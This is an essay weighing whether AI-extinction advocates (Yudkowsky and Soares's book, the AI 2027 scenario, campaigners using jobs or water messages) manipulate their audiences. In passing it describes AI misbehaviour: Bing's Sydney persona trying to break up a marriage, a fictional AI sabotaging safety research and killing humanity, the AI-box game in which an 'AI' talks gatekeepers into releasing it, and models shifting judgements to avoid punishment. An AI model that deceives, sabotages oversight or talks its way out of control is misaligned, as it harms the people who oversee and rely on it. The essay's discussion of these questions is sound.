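Warning people about AI is also Yudkowsky and Soares's job, which gives them some reason to keep raising the alarm. But the best-known accusation about profiting from fear of AI doesn't fit them. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses OpenAI of marketing its products by making them sound scary, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop anyone from building such products.

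The book's title slightly overstates Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also on the website, explains that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend lifting a vial of poison to his lips. A miracle cure might save him, but nobody would stop to mention it. Stated literally, the claim is that people will die "with very high probability". Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, had the impression that Yudkowsky and Soares were defending a figure above 98%, and at those odds it is ordinary English to say "you'll die".

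The comparison is imperfect because the friend already knows what poison does, so the shout only has to tell him what is in the vial. Most of the book's readers have not accepted that superintelligence is lethal, and for them the title asserts the claim in dispute. They need arguments as well as a warning, and the book offers some.

### What reviewers thought was misleading

Raymond Arnold defended the book in *The title is reasonable* (2025). He had heard three kinds of complaint: that the authors had exaggerated, that they were wildly overconfident and would damage everyone's credibility, and that simple, eye-catching views were crowding out more accurate ones. Only the first is an accusation of insincerity, and Arnold thinks it is plainly false, because the authors' years of consistent writing show that they "do just literally believe the title". He sympathized most with the third. He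 put the chance that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence at only about 60%, and Mowshowitz would insert "probably" before "dies".

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with both authors, objects in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the book's full thesis is conditional on present techniques but its title is not. He is sympathetic to the conditional version, but has "a huge problem with equivocating" between the two. A reader persuaded of the conditional thesis could come away believing the unconditional title. By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, researchers may have had years of practice with powerful AIs that fall short of superintelligence, and he says the book barely discusses whether that would help.

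A commenter on Arnold's essay called this a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Arnold answered that techniques produced by ordinary progress in the field would still be "anything like" current ones, so the thesis would still apply to them. He conceded that people could reasonably disagree about how different the techniques would have to be.

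On the trickery account, this equivocation is manipulative only if Yudkowsky and Soares think the condition matters and hope readers will forget it. Shlegeris reports that they are confident it won't matter, so to them the two versions are nearly equivalent. The equivocation is then a gap in the argument, which is how Shlegeris treats it. He still happily recommends the book to people who know nothing about AI.

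Other critics object to the storytelling. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say the book's title led them to expect evidence, but they found vague theoretical arguments illustrated by long parables and analogies. (They are not neutral, since they mention that their own critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.) In *The Perils of Parables*, a blogger called cowtrix makes a similar complaint about the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky, calling its parables a "deceptively irrational rhetorical tool".

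Arnold's defence of the Sable story rests on how it handles objections. Whenever a reader might think that humans would block the AI's next move, the authors grant the point and list other moves it could make. He adds that they avoided technology without existing examples. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, agrees that parts of the story sound plausible, but points out that it also includes tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond.

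Clara Collier makes the most damaging criticism of the book's honesty, though she doesn't accuse anyone of lying. She calls its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". One of her examples is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage. The book uses Sydney to show that AIs develop in strange ways, but doesn't mention that developers have since made such behaviour very rare. It later argues that research on today's AIs will be useless for controlling a superintelligence. If that justifies leaving out the developers' progress, it seems to rule out using Sydney as evidence too, and the writers would be giving readers a reason they don't accept themselves.

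They could answer that developers who can't control a weak system presumably can't control a strong one, whereas success with a weak system may not carry over. So someone could honestly think that Sydney's behaviour is informative and its repair is not. But readers can't weigh that answer unless they know the repair happened.

Collier also doubts that the printed reasons are the ones that convinced the authors. The book stresses that developers grow modern AIs by training them rather than designing them piece by piece, but Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, even though he assumed then that people would design them piece by piece. Arnold, a friendlier reader, noticed something similar. MIRI had run workshops on how to build an AI that lets people correct its mistakes, and the mathematicians there never found a really good idea. Arnold recalls a passage, perhaps from an earlier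 draft of the website, that gave this failure as the real reason for the authors' confidence. He thinks they should at least have mentioned it in the book. *Resources for Introduction* says the book was meant to cover "the entire core argument".

This looks like a milder fault than offering reasons one doesn't accept. Yudkowsky and Soares left out a technical reason that few readers could follow. They would be manipulating people in Mills's sense only if they thought the reasons they kept were bad, and there is no sign of that.

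### Soares's advice on tone

A few months before the book came out, Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urged others who worry about AI to speak up. He had noticed that if a speaker acts as if it is shameful to believe that AI will kill us all, listeners tend to treat the belief as shameful, and if he acts as if the threat is obvious and serious, they are more likely to take it seriously. So he advised people to share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible".

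This advice is about manner, and a confident manner adds nothing to the case that AI is dangerous. Soares recommended it partly because it works. He and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse the book, and five responded with strong praise, though he admits that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. A carelessness theorist would ask whether he would have recommended a timid tone if that had worked better. He probably would not have, since friends regularly told him that he was too attached to honesty to be effective.

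In the comments, Shlegeris agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it a mistake to act as if a belief is obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. He argued that speakers should talk differently to people who agree, people who disagree and people who have never considered the question. In his view, listeners who hear a contentious claim presented as obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and will feel less able to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" He admitted that a blogger had criticised one of his own talks for the same fault.

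Soares replied that it is kind and usually helpful to consider what the other person believes, and that he was "not advocating that anyone pretend they think something is obvious" when they don't. He mainly wanted to keep people from getting lost in disputes about whether the chance of extinction is 25% or 90%. In his view, an official who asks how bad things look should hear that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless. He has since reworded his advice and now tells people to remember "how straightforward and sensible and widely supported the key elements are".

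His reply would be a good answer to an accusation of insincerity, but Shlegeris had not made one. A speaker can honestly find something obvious and still give the false impression that every sensible person in the room does too. On the trickery account, this is manipulation if he knows that some of them don't and wants the doubters to feel alone, but only tactless if he has forgotten that they might disagree. In either case, the listener who feels unable to ask "why do you think that?" doesn't get to hear the speaker's reasons.

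The phrase "widely supported" also needs care. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what he thinks he knows that the Nobel laureates, the heads of the AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. That is a fair question for someone who denies any serious danger. It would be misleading as a defence of the book's title, because many of those experts think that the danger is real and that humanity has a decent chance of surviving.

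The advice is also harder to follow honestly for people who are less sure than Soares. One commenter, who puts the risk at 25%, said he couldn't honestly announce "this is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping might make things worse. Another, who rejects the book's thesis, sensibly proposed amending the advice so that each person works out which position they can state without embarrassment and then states it plainly.

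Some of Soares's examples avoid the problem that Shlegeris described. One of them, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death," is very blunt, but a reader noticed that such statements only report what the speaker thinks, which leaves the listener free to disagree.

### Yudkowsky's own rules

Yudkowsky has written more than almost anyone about how to avoid believing things for bad reasons. In his 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*, he imagines two sealed boxes, one containing a diamond. A clever arguer, paid by the owner of one box, writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in that box, then fills the space above with whatever evidence favours it. An honest inquirer looks at all the evidence before writing the last line. Yudkowsky's point is that only the process that produced the last line can make it trustworthy, so adding good arguments later doesn't make it more so.

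In another essay from that year, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he warned against treating stories as forecasts. A storyteller has to choose a single sequence of events instead of spreading expectations over many possibilities, as a forecaster can, and the story affects people's thinking even when they know it is invented. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, had already described an experiment on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher figures because the extra detail made the story easier to believe, even though two events can never be more likely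 together than one of them alone.

By these standards, it is risky to put three chapters about Sable in front of the public. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review by a self-described semi-outsider, accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares can construct a plausible narrative but asks whether it is true.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges the problem, warning that nobody can predict the future by weighing gloomy tales against happy ones "like marbles on a scale". Its example is a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end that way, but such a specific prediction would be no more likely. The website likens hopeful stories about superintelligence to the ones about purple whales.

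Sable's story is just as specific. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it stands for a great many routes to the same end, whereas the happy endings all need one narrow route. They may be right, but only the argument about what AIs will aim at could show it. The story can illustrate that argument but can't add to it, and a reader who finds Sable more convincing than the argument has made the mistake that Yudkowsky spent years describing. Arnold observes that the book keeps listing the AI's other options, which counts in its favour here because it makes the story a little more like a forecast.

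Yudkowsky's skill at persuasion also gives him reason to be cautious about treating a persuaded reader as evidence that he is right. The Spectator describes a 2002 experiment in which he played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. The gatekeepers knew that the AI was supposed to be dangerous, and he had two hours and nothing of value to offer. At least two of them opened the box.

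Collier thinks the book also fails the test of the clever arguer. Yudkowsky once doubted that neural networks would amount to much, which he has admitted was a mistake. Today's AI systems are nothing like the ones he expected, yet his conclusion is the same as it was in 2008. He could reply that it never depended on how the systems would be built. He gave a similar reply when Collier objected that the book needs AI to improve very suddenly and hardly defends that assumption, saying that his arguments don't require it. A conclusion can survive the loss of one argument if others support it, but if no discovery about AI in seventeen years has changed this one, it is reasonable to wonder what evidence could.

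### Believing it on poor grounds

Collier may be right that Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than their evidence allows. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Scott Alexander noted on Slate Star Codex that people who say they are 99% sure of their answers to trivia questions get about 20% of them wrong. Nanda argues that the future of AI is too complicated, and the data too thin, for anyone to justify putting the risk above 98%, though he thinks a figure above 20% is easy to defend.

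Nanda nevertheless denies that the authors committed "any great epistemic sin", and thinks they are acting reasonably given what they believe. One could therefore argue that their fault, if any, is overconfidence rather than manipulation. Noggle similarly blamed the sincere racist for his belief, not for manipulating anyone. The distinction matters because people should argue with someone who is overconfident but be wary of listening at all to someone who is manipulative. If the authors are merely overconfident, then The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is right that all that matters about the book is whether its claim is correct.

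The best-known argument that sincerity is not enough comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the mathematician W. K. Clifford. He described a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe to carry emigrants, but talks himself out of his doubts and watches it leave, untroubled. It sinks, and everyone drowns. Clifford held that the man was guilty of their deaths however sincere he was, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". If Clifford is right, a writer who is negligent about evidence may likewise be at fault for the resulting book, even if the writer sincerely believes it.

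Clifford's example shows that sincerity is a poor excuse for the harm a negligent person causes, but not that the person is guilty of manipulation. Like someone who negligently raises a false alarm, an author with poor grounds for predicting extinction might be to blame for frightening people and for any bad laws that followed, without having manipulated anybody.

Klenk wrote about carelessness in choosing a method of persuasion, but his account seems to extend naturally to carelessness about the reasons themselves. To care whether a method shows people good reasons, a persuader has to care whether the reasons are good. If she stopped checking them years ago, she isn't taking that care, however much work she puts into presenting them. This extension would distinguish an advocate who examined the evidence and misjudged it from one who no longer examines it.

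Yudkowsky and Soares fall somewhere between the two, because they neglected part of the evidence but were far from indifferent to it. They have answered a great many objections, in the book and on a website that is much too long to read through. But Collier complains that the objections in chapter five all date from 2008 or earlier, and Shlegeris thinks the pair passed over the most important ones.

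Later evidence may also support the book's claims. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* is unfavourable, but the reviewer moved some way towards the book's view of AI after reading about a newer experiment. AI models that had given favourable judgements about 74% of the time did so only 3% of the time when told that favourable judgements would lead to punishment. He took this as a sign that the models are guided by expected consequences. Results like this make the belief better grounded now, but they can't show that the authors had good enough grounds when they published, just as a safe voyage would not have cleared the shipowner.

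The grounds for a claim also matter more when the audience can't check it. Nanda can compare a claim of 98% with his own knowledge of the field and reject it. A family doctor who reads the book can't, and may reasonably assume that nobody would write so flatly without overwhelming evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that even a fifty-fifty chance of extinction would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. So they could have argued for their policy from a claim that many more experts would accept. They chose the stronger claim because they believe it, and on the trickery account that is candour. A carelessness theorist would ask whether they had checked the step from 50% to 98% as thoroughly as the doctor would assume.

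## AI 2027: a vivid scenario whose authors had doubts about the date

Yudkowsky and Soares put roughly what they believed on the cover of their book. The year in the title of *AI 2027* is earlier than any of its authors would have given as an even bet. They were just as sincere about the danger, but people can believe in a catastrophe without fully believing the account of it they give the public.

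*AI 2027* is a story about the near future that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work and wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates its own programming early in 2027, China steals its best model, and about a year later AI far surpasses people at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race with China continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a slowdown of a few months narrowly succeeds.

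The authors wanted the story to move people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the subject "feels more pressing or real" as a scenario than as an abstract argument. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had called rhetoric a symmetric weapon, volunteered to rewrite the text. In AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the others write that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours."

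There is good evidence that Kokotajlo believed in the danger and thought it was close. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then at about 50%. He uses AGI to mean AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all mental work.

### The year in the title

A forecaster who names a date may mean the year she thinks most likely (her mode) or the date by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened (her median). Suppose she gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027 and 16% in 2028, and spreads the other 49% thinly over the decades after that. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2028, and she thinks there is a 65% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

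Kokotajlo was in roughly this position. His median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and kept 2027 as his mode. His colleagues expected later dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement on the scenario's website, gives dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, only much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, one exists by early 2027. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed estimates. The AGI figures below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

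| Forecaster | Superhuman coder: median and 80% range, April 2025 | AGI: median, April 2025 | AGI: median, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | – | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Jurkovic | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | – | – |
| FutureSearch | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) | – | – |

Alexander wrote in his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He added that he and the other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He did not give separate figures for Larsen or Dean.

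Kokotajlo found *What 2027 Looks Like* an appealing title because the project was inspired by the success of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he had written in 2021. A co-author later said in an online discussion that Kokotajlo was leading the project and had the final say, though it might have been reasonable to push for a date between their views. The co-author had given some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but said that how well the idea would spread was not an explicit consideration.

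None of this looks like a plan to mislead readers. 2027 was Kokotajlo's honest median when the project began, and the scenario kept that date after he changed his estimate. But 2027 was never Lifland's median. When he wrote the first draft in early 2024, his median for AGI was 2038.

Lifland and many of his co-authors also had doubts about the most frightening part of the story, human extinction. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks it less than 50% likely that an AI with goals of its own would kill all humans, since keeping them alive might take very few of its resources. Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote. Yet the ending they considered likelier finishes with extinction or something very near it. They included the other ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. That counts in their favour, though a reader still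 can't tell from the prose which details they would have bet on.

### Where the doubts appeared

The authors did publish their doubts about the date. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would go more slowly in about four cases out of five. The supplement listed the medians and the very wide ranges around them. The authors also wrote that April 2027 was the last point in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction", but this was on their *About Us* page, to explain where their role-playing exercise begins.

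So readers could find this information if they looked for it, but those who read only the story saw the year 2027 in its title. The AI Futures Project maintains that it emphasised its uncertainty several times in the scenario, but concedes that it did not report the old medians "very prominently". It has since added a paragraph about this to the foreword. In December 2025 the authors also added a disclaimer to the supplement, stating that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

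### Complaints from readers and complaints about newspapers

Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, examined the forecasting model and its code, and suspected that people took the project seriously because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for pointing out several mistakes but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They later disclosed a bug that had shifted the model's median forecast for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

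Another critic didn't object to guesswork when nothing better was available, but thought the front page should have called the scenario a best guess. After hearing several of the authors speak, this critic also suspected that they did not intuitively believe their own estimates. One author accepted that part of the forecast was guesswork, supposed that the suspicion came from poor communication about the dates, and hoped to do better in future. That explanation is plausible, because an audience that has read "2027" and then hears a speaker say "around 2031" will naturally wonder which date he believes.

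Early in 2026, several newspapers reported that a leading expert had postponed the possible destruction of humanity. The authors replied that they had never been confident about 2027. They also objected that the articles compared the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one, and mistook Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's. They wrote to the newspapers, and the only one that answered denied making a mistake.

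The authors were right about the statistics. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. But they could hardly expect journalists to know that the year in the title was a mode (the single most likely year) rather than a median.

The forecasts have kept moving. Improvements to the team's model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), pushed its median for full coding automation back by three to five years. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) says Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" towards earlier dates in early 2026, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved slightly earlier again. Even if events prove the title right, the complaint would remain, because it is about what the authors believed in April 2025 and what readers took them to believe.

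Lifland regrets that some people fixated on the exact year, which happened more than the team had expected. He also told AXRP that many readers had moved "in the right direction", towards thinking that AGI could come quickly, and that this was more or less what the team was trying to say. A defender of the title argued that no other title would have attracted as much attention.

### Schneider's double bind

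Climate scientists had faced this problem much earlier. In 1989 Stephen Schneider, one of the best known of them, told the magazine *Discover* that scientists have promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But they are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support, which requires a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have." He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could resolve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

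Opponents have quoted the passage ever since, often without its last sentence. The *Detroit News* left it out in an editorial that same year, and Schneider complained about it then and for years afterwards. The omission makes him seem to recommend dishonesty, when he was describing a temptation he hoped to resist.

The people who cut the sentence did roughly what they accused Schneider of doing. By leaving it out, they could quote him accurately and still give readers a false belief about him. Many of them no doubt sincerely thought he was an alarmist.

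Restoring the sentence does not solve the problem, because a scientist who hopes to be both honest and effective still has to decide what to do when she can't be both. Schneider later gave more practical advice. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and wanted scientists to back up short public statements with longer articles and books that set out the doubts in full.

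*AI 2027* followed the second part of this advice almost exactly, with long and candid supplements. It neglected the first part, because a single year in the title conveys urgency and no uncertainty. One critic thought a title like "AI 2027–2047" would have been harder to misread. Even that range would be too narrow, because in the team's later model the 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence are more than a century apart. Someone else in that discussion complained that forecasters always include about a dozen caveats and readers always ignore them. If forecasters can predict this, they have a good reason to put one caveat where readers can't miss it.

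### Withholding evidence from someone for a true conclusion

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that an advocate who leaves out her doubts may be manipulating her audience even if everything she says is true and well argued. In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to react that way, so she deliberately leaves those facts out.

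Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". On his definition, a persuader does it if all of the following are true.

1. She aims to persuade someone of a thesis.
2. She holds the thesis to be true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately does not mention it, because she is concerned that it would mislead him.
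5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Sincerity is part of this definition, so nobody can use it as a defence.

The last condition excuses lawyers and salespeople, because everyone expects them to give one side. Breakey also doesn't object to someone short of time who concentrates on what she considers her best arguments. He objects to Anna because Bob has not agreed to let her choose his evidence, and because she could not tell Bob what she was doing without spoiling it. She has also decided that she can judge the facts better than Bob can, and has acted on that without telling him.

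Noggle would judge Anna differently. He also counts omission as manipulation, as with the charity that keeps quiet about its overheads, but only if the persuader thinks the missing facts are relevant to the decision. Anna thinks the facts about fetal development would mislead Bob and that she is keeping his attention where it belongs, so by Noggle's standard she is not manipulating him. Breakey's standard instead depends on what Bob would have considered relevant.

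This looks like the standard Noggle rejected, under which the target's own ideals decide what counts as manipulation. But Breakey's version is narrower. It allows an advocate to try to frighten a man who thinks all fear of AI is silly, as long as she does not hide facts he would want to weigh.

A trickery theorist can also accept much of what Breakey says. Breakey observes that persuaders usually present themselves as frank and fully informed because that makes them more convincing. If Anna lets Bob think she is telling him everything important, she is trying to give him a false belief about herself, which is manipulation on Noggle's account too. Breakey and Noggle would still disagree if Anna gave no such impression, but Bob would then have some reason to look elsewhere for the other side.

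*AI 2027* meets most of Breakey's conditions. Its authors wanted to persuade people that superhuman AI might come very soon, and they believed it. They knew that their own medians were later, and that many readers would find this reassuring. Readers of a forecast also expect the forecasters to report what they think. But *AI 2027* may not meet the fourth condition, because Breakey counts a fact hidden in the fine print as withheld only if the persuader put it there to suppress it. Alexander announced the later medians to a large readership on the day of the launch, which suggests that the team wasn't trying to suppress them. Breakey's charge fails unless it turns out that the team kept the medians off the front page because they would have calmed people down.

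He also makes allowances for people who write for the general public, because they can't address every reader's concerns. That would excuse little here, since the missing caveat would have fit in one sentence.

The authors fare worse under the carelessness account. "It would be annoying to change" is not a reason to think the date will help readers see anything. But the team offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. People who don't care whether they are giving others good reasons rarely pay to have those reasons corrected. The authors seem to have taken great care over the forecast but rather little over the impression its title would make.

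### Can the stakes justify it?

An advocate who withholds her doubts on purpose can still argue that the stakes justify it. Most philosophers would allow this argument, since if manipulation is only *pro tanto* wrong, a large enough danger can outweigh the wrong, as when an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Breakey himself allows that the consequences might be decisive in rare, urgent and high-stakes circumstances.

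The bomb example is persuasive partly because the interrogator knows that there is a bomb and that the captive knows where it is, and he has no honest way of getting the answer in time. The captive is also trying to kill people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions her evil intention as a further consideration that might outweigh the wrong of manipulating her. An advocate's audience isn't trying to kill anyone, and is listening to the advocate to find out whether there is a bomb.

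She usually has an honest alternative too. The AI Futures Project could have written at the top of its story that the authors' median forecasts ranged from 2028 into the 2030s, and that even a modest chance of 2027 was alarming. Some readers might have been less gripped. But on the *pro tanto* view, she should use an honest method if it works nearly as well.

She may reply that "nearly" is not good enough when the stakes are so high. If withholding her doubts lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, then with about eight billion people alive it saves 8,000 lives on average, which would outweigh almost any amount of misleading. But if a wrong can be outweighed this way, anyone who thinks humanity is in danger will always find it outweighed, and can justify a noble lie as easily as a missing caveat.

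Anyone else who is sincerely alarmed can make the same calculation. It would justify an entrepreneur in hiding the risks of AI if he thinks every year of delay will cost millions of lives, and a sincere racist in hiding whatever would calm his listeners. The plea from the stakes depends on the fear being well grounded, so if an advocate's fear is well grounded and theirs are not, she has a justification that they lack. But they will all believe that their own grounds are good. Breakey points out that people tend to overrate their own rationality, so those who plan to manage other people's beliefs are likely to think it justified more often than it is. A person deciding whether to grant herself this exception should therefore ask whether she would want her opponents to have it too.

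Exaggeration can also persuade fewer people than honesty if it is discovered. Suppose an honest warning would persuade 30 people in a hundred and an exaggerated one 40, but only 15 would remain persuaded after learning of the exaggeration. Exaggerating would then persuade more people on average only if the chance of discovery were below 40%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of discovery is high for a forecast with a year in its title, because anyone can check it when the year is over. Other people who warn about AI would also lose some credibility, including those who never named a date.

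Concealment may even make the next honest warning harder to give. The philosopher Stephen John has argued that climate scientists should sometimes keep quiet about how science works, because laypeople have an idealised picture of it and mistake normal practice for misconduct. Breakey answers that this treats people's beliefs as a means to an end, and notes John's observation that concealment can strengthen the naive picture that caused the problem. Similarly, people who have learned from a title that a forecast is a single year will take the next revision as an admission of failure, much as the newspapers did.

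An advocate who expects catastrophe very soon could dismiss all of this, because future trust matters little if nobody will be alive. So the people most convinced that disaster is near have the least reason to protect their reputation for honesty. *AI 2027* could not be defended this way, because by their own median forecasts its authors would probably still need the public to believe them after 2027.

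## Campaigning on other harms while fearing extinction: Andrew Ng's complaint

The AI Futures Project should have made its doubts about a date more prominent, but it told readers what it was really worried about. An advocate who fears extinction could instead campaign on an issue the public cares about more, such as jobs or water.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, objects to this sort of campaigning in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to his readers from spring 2026. He respects the "intellectual honesty" of anyone sincerely concerned about a specific effect of AI, such as extinction, although he deeply disagrees with people who expect it. He complains about organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. When opponents of AI make an argument, he considers whether their position is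 consistent or whether they "are just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public".

Most of the culprits Ng lists are acting out of self-interest, such as big AI companies that call AI dangerous to block free open-source competitors. Someone who fears extinction may have no commercial interest, but she has another motive for campaigning on other harms. If she thinks everyone's life is at stake and finds that people won't act on that, she may feel obliged to give them a reason they will act on.

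### The study behind the letter

Ng cites a "large study" of such messages by a UK group he doesn't name. He probably means a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, describes the trial. The Lab registered its plan in advance, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act afterwards. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction lowest at 14. These scores are not percentages of people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and by the end more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

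The Lab was open about the purpose of its research. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab listed job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk among the harms to test. It promised evidence that campaigners and funders could use immediately, and offered to advise at least two advocacy organisations on messaging.

Ng is right that the study was meant to help campaigners choose their messages, and he reports its main result correctly. He is less accurate when he describes the messages as designed to raise alarm. The Lab started from polls in which most people were already concerned about AI, and it wanted to know what would turn that concern into action. Ng also writes that job losses and harm to children motivate people, but job losses came well below environmental harm in the trial, and the founder's post gives no separate score for harm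 to children. That claim better fits *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised people most and those about extinction least.

Neither study can show that anyone is insincere, because an experiment can measure which reasons move the public but not whether the campaigners who later use those reasons believe them. The Lab has been open about its concern for the bigger dangers. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it regretted that protests about AI had addressed "specific harms rather than the larger systemic risks AI poses".

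### A reason the advocate doesn't accept

Suppose the advocate with the film reads about the trial. A company wants to build a data centre outside her town, and she goes door to door warning people that it will drain the reservoir. She has studied the company's figures, believes them, and thinks the effect will be trivial. She wants to stop the data centre because the company will use it to train more powerful AI.

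Keith Dowding's account of honest persuasion has two conditions. The persuader must offer reasons she herself holds for her conclusion, and she must intend to find the truth together with her listener. The second condition means she doesn't deliberately hide opposing considerations and is willing to change her mind.

The advocate breaks the first condition whenever she canvasses her neighbours. She sincerely believes that AI threatens a catastrophe and that nobody should build the data centre, but the reason she gives them is not her own, and she doesn't think it is a good one. The sincerity defence fails at its fourth premise because she is trying to make people believe something about the reservoir that she thinks is false. Mills, who describes manipulators as using reasons for their effect, would agree. She resembles Gorin's candidate Green, who feared climate change but campaigned only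 on other issues, except that Green's arguments were good.

Dowding's condition doesn't require the reason to be a good one. Someone who recommends a Covid vaccine because none of her vaccinated friends has caught the disease is offering weak evidence, but if she takes it to be evidence, she is persuading people honestly. An advocate who believed an exaggerated article about data centres would be misinformed and would misinform her neighbours, but she wouldn't be manipulating them. Ng thinks the public already believes data centres are far worse for the environment than they are. If he is right, many of the people he calls propagandists may simply be mistaken.

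It is also not enough for her to believe the facts she mentions. She could truthfully tell her neighbours how many litres of water the data centre will use each day, and let the number frighten them. But if she thinks the town has water to spare, she doesn't believe the number is a reason to refuse permission.

The conditions also rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. She will want her neighbours to be angry, because anger seems to get people to act, and she is angry herself. But she is angry with companies for gambling with everyone's life, while her neighbours are angry about a reservoir she thinks is in no danger. She doesn't share their anger, because sharing an emotion means feeling it about the same thing. Noggle's test also rules out her appeal, because she thinks anger about the reservoir doesn't fit the situation.

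### A reason she thinks minor

Most real advocates are probably less cynical than this. An advocate might think the data centre will put some strain on the reservoir, and see this as a real but small reason to oppose it.

It is unclear whether she now meets Dowding's first condition, which may be too strict anyway. Whitfield objects that it excludes honest arguments from premises that only the listener accepts. For example, she could say, "I don't worry much about the reservoir myself, but you do, so look at what the company's own figures imply." The reason isn't hers, but she has told her neighbour so, and he can decide what to make of it.

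A later revision of Dowding's account relaxes both conditions. The persuader must now consider her reason suitable, meaning that she thinks it supports the conclusion, even if it wouldn't settle the question for her. For example, a teetotaller can recommend a local brewery's beer over a multinational's without intending to drink either. The persuader also no longer has to join her listener in a search for the truth, but she must intend to give relevant and truthful information and not to hide anything pertinent about her intentions.

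Suppose a data centre will strain a town's reservoir a little. An advocate who says so has given a suitable reason, but one who says it will leave the town without water has not been truthful. It is harder to judge an advocate who describes the strain accurately and never mentions AI.

Under the revised account, the advocate can usefully ask what she would want to know if she were making the decision herself. She would surely want to know that the person at the door would oppose the data centre even if it used no water. Suppose the company offers to recycle all its water, and the neighbours think they have won. The following week the advocate returns with a leaflet about noise, and if the company deals with the noise, she will find another objection. Each leaflet may be accurate, but she knew her neighbours were wrong to believe they were bargaining over a problem the company could solve.

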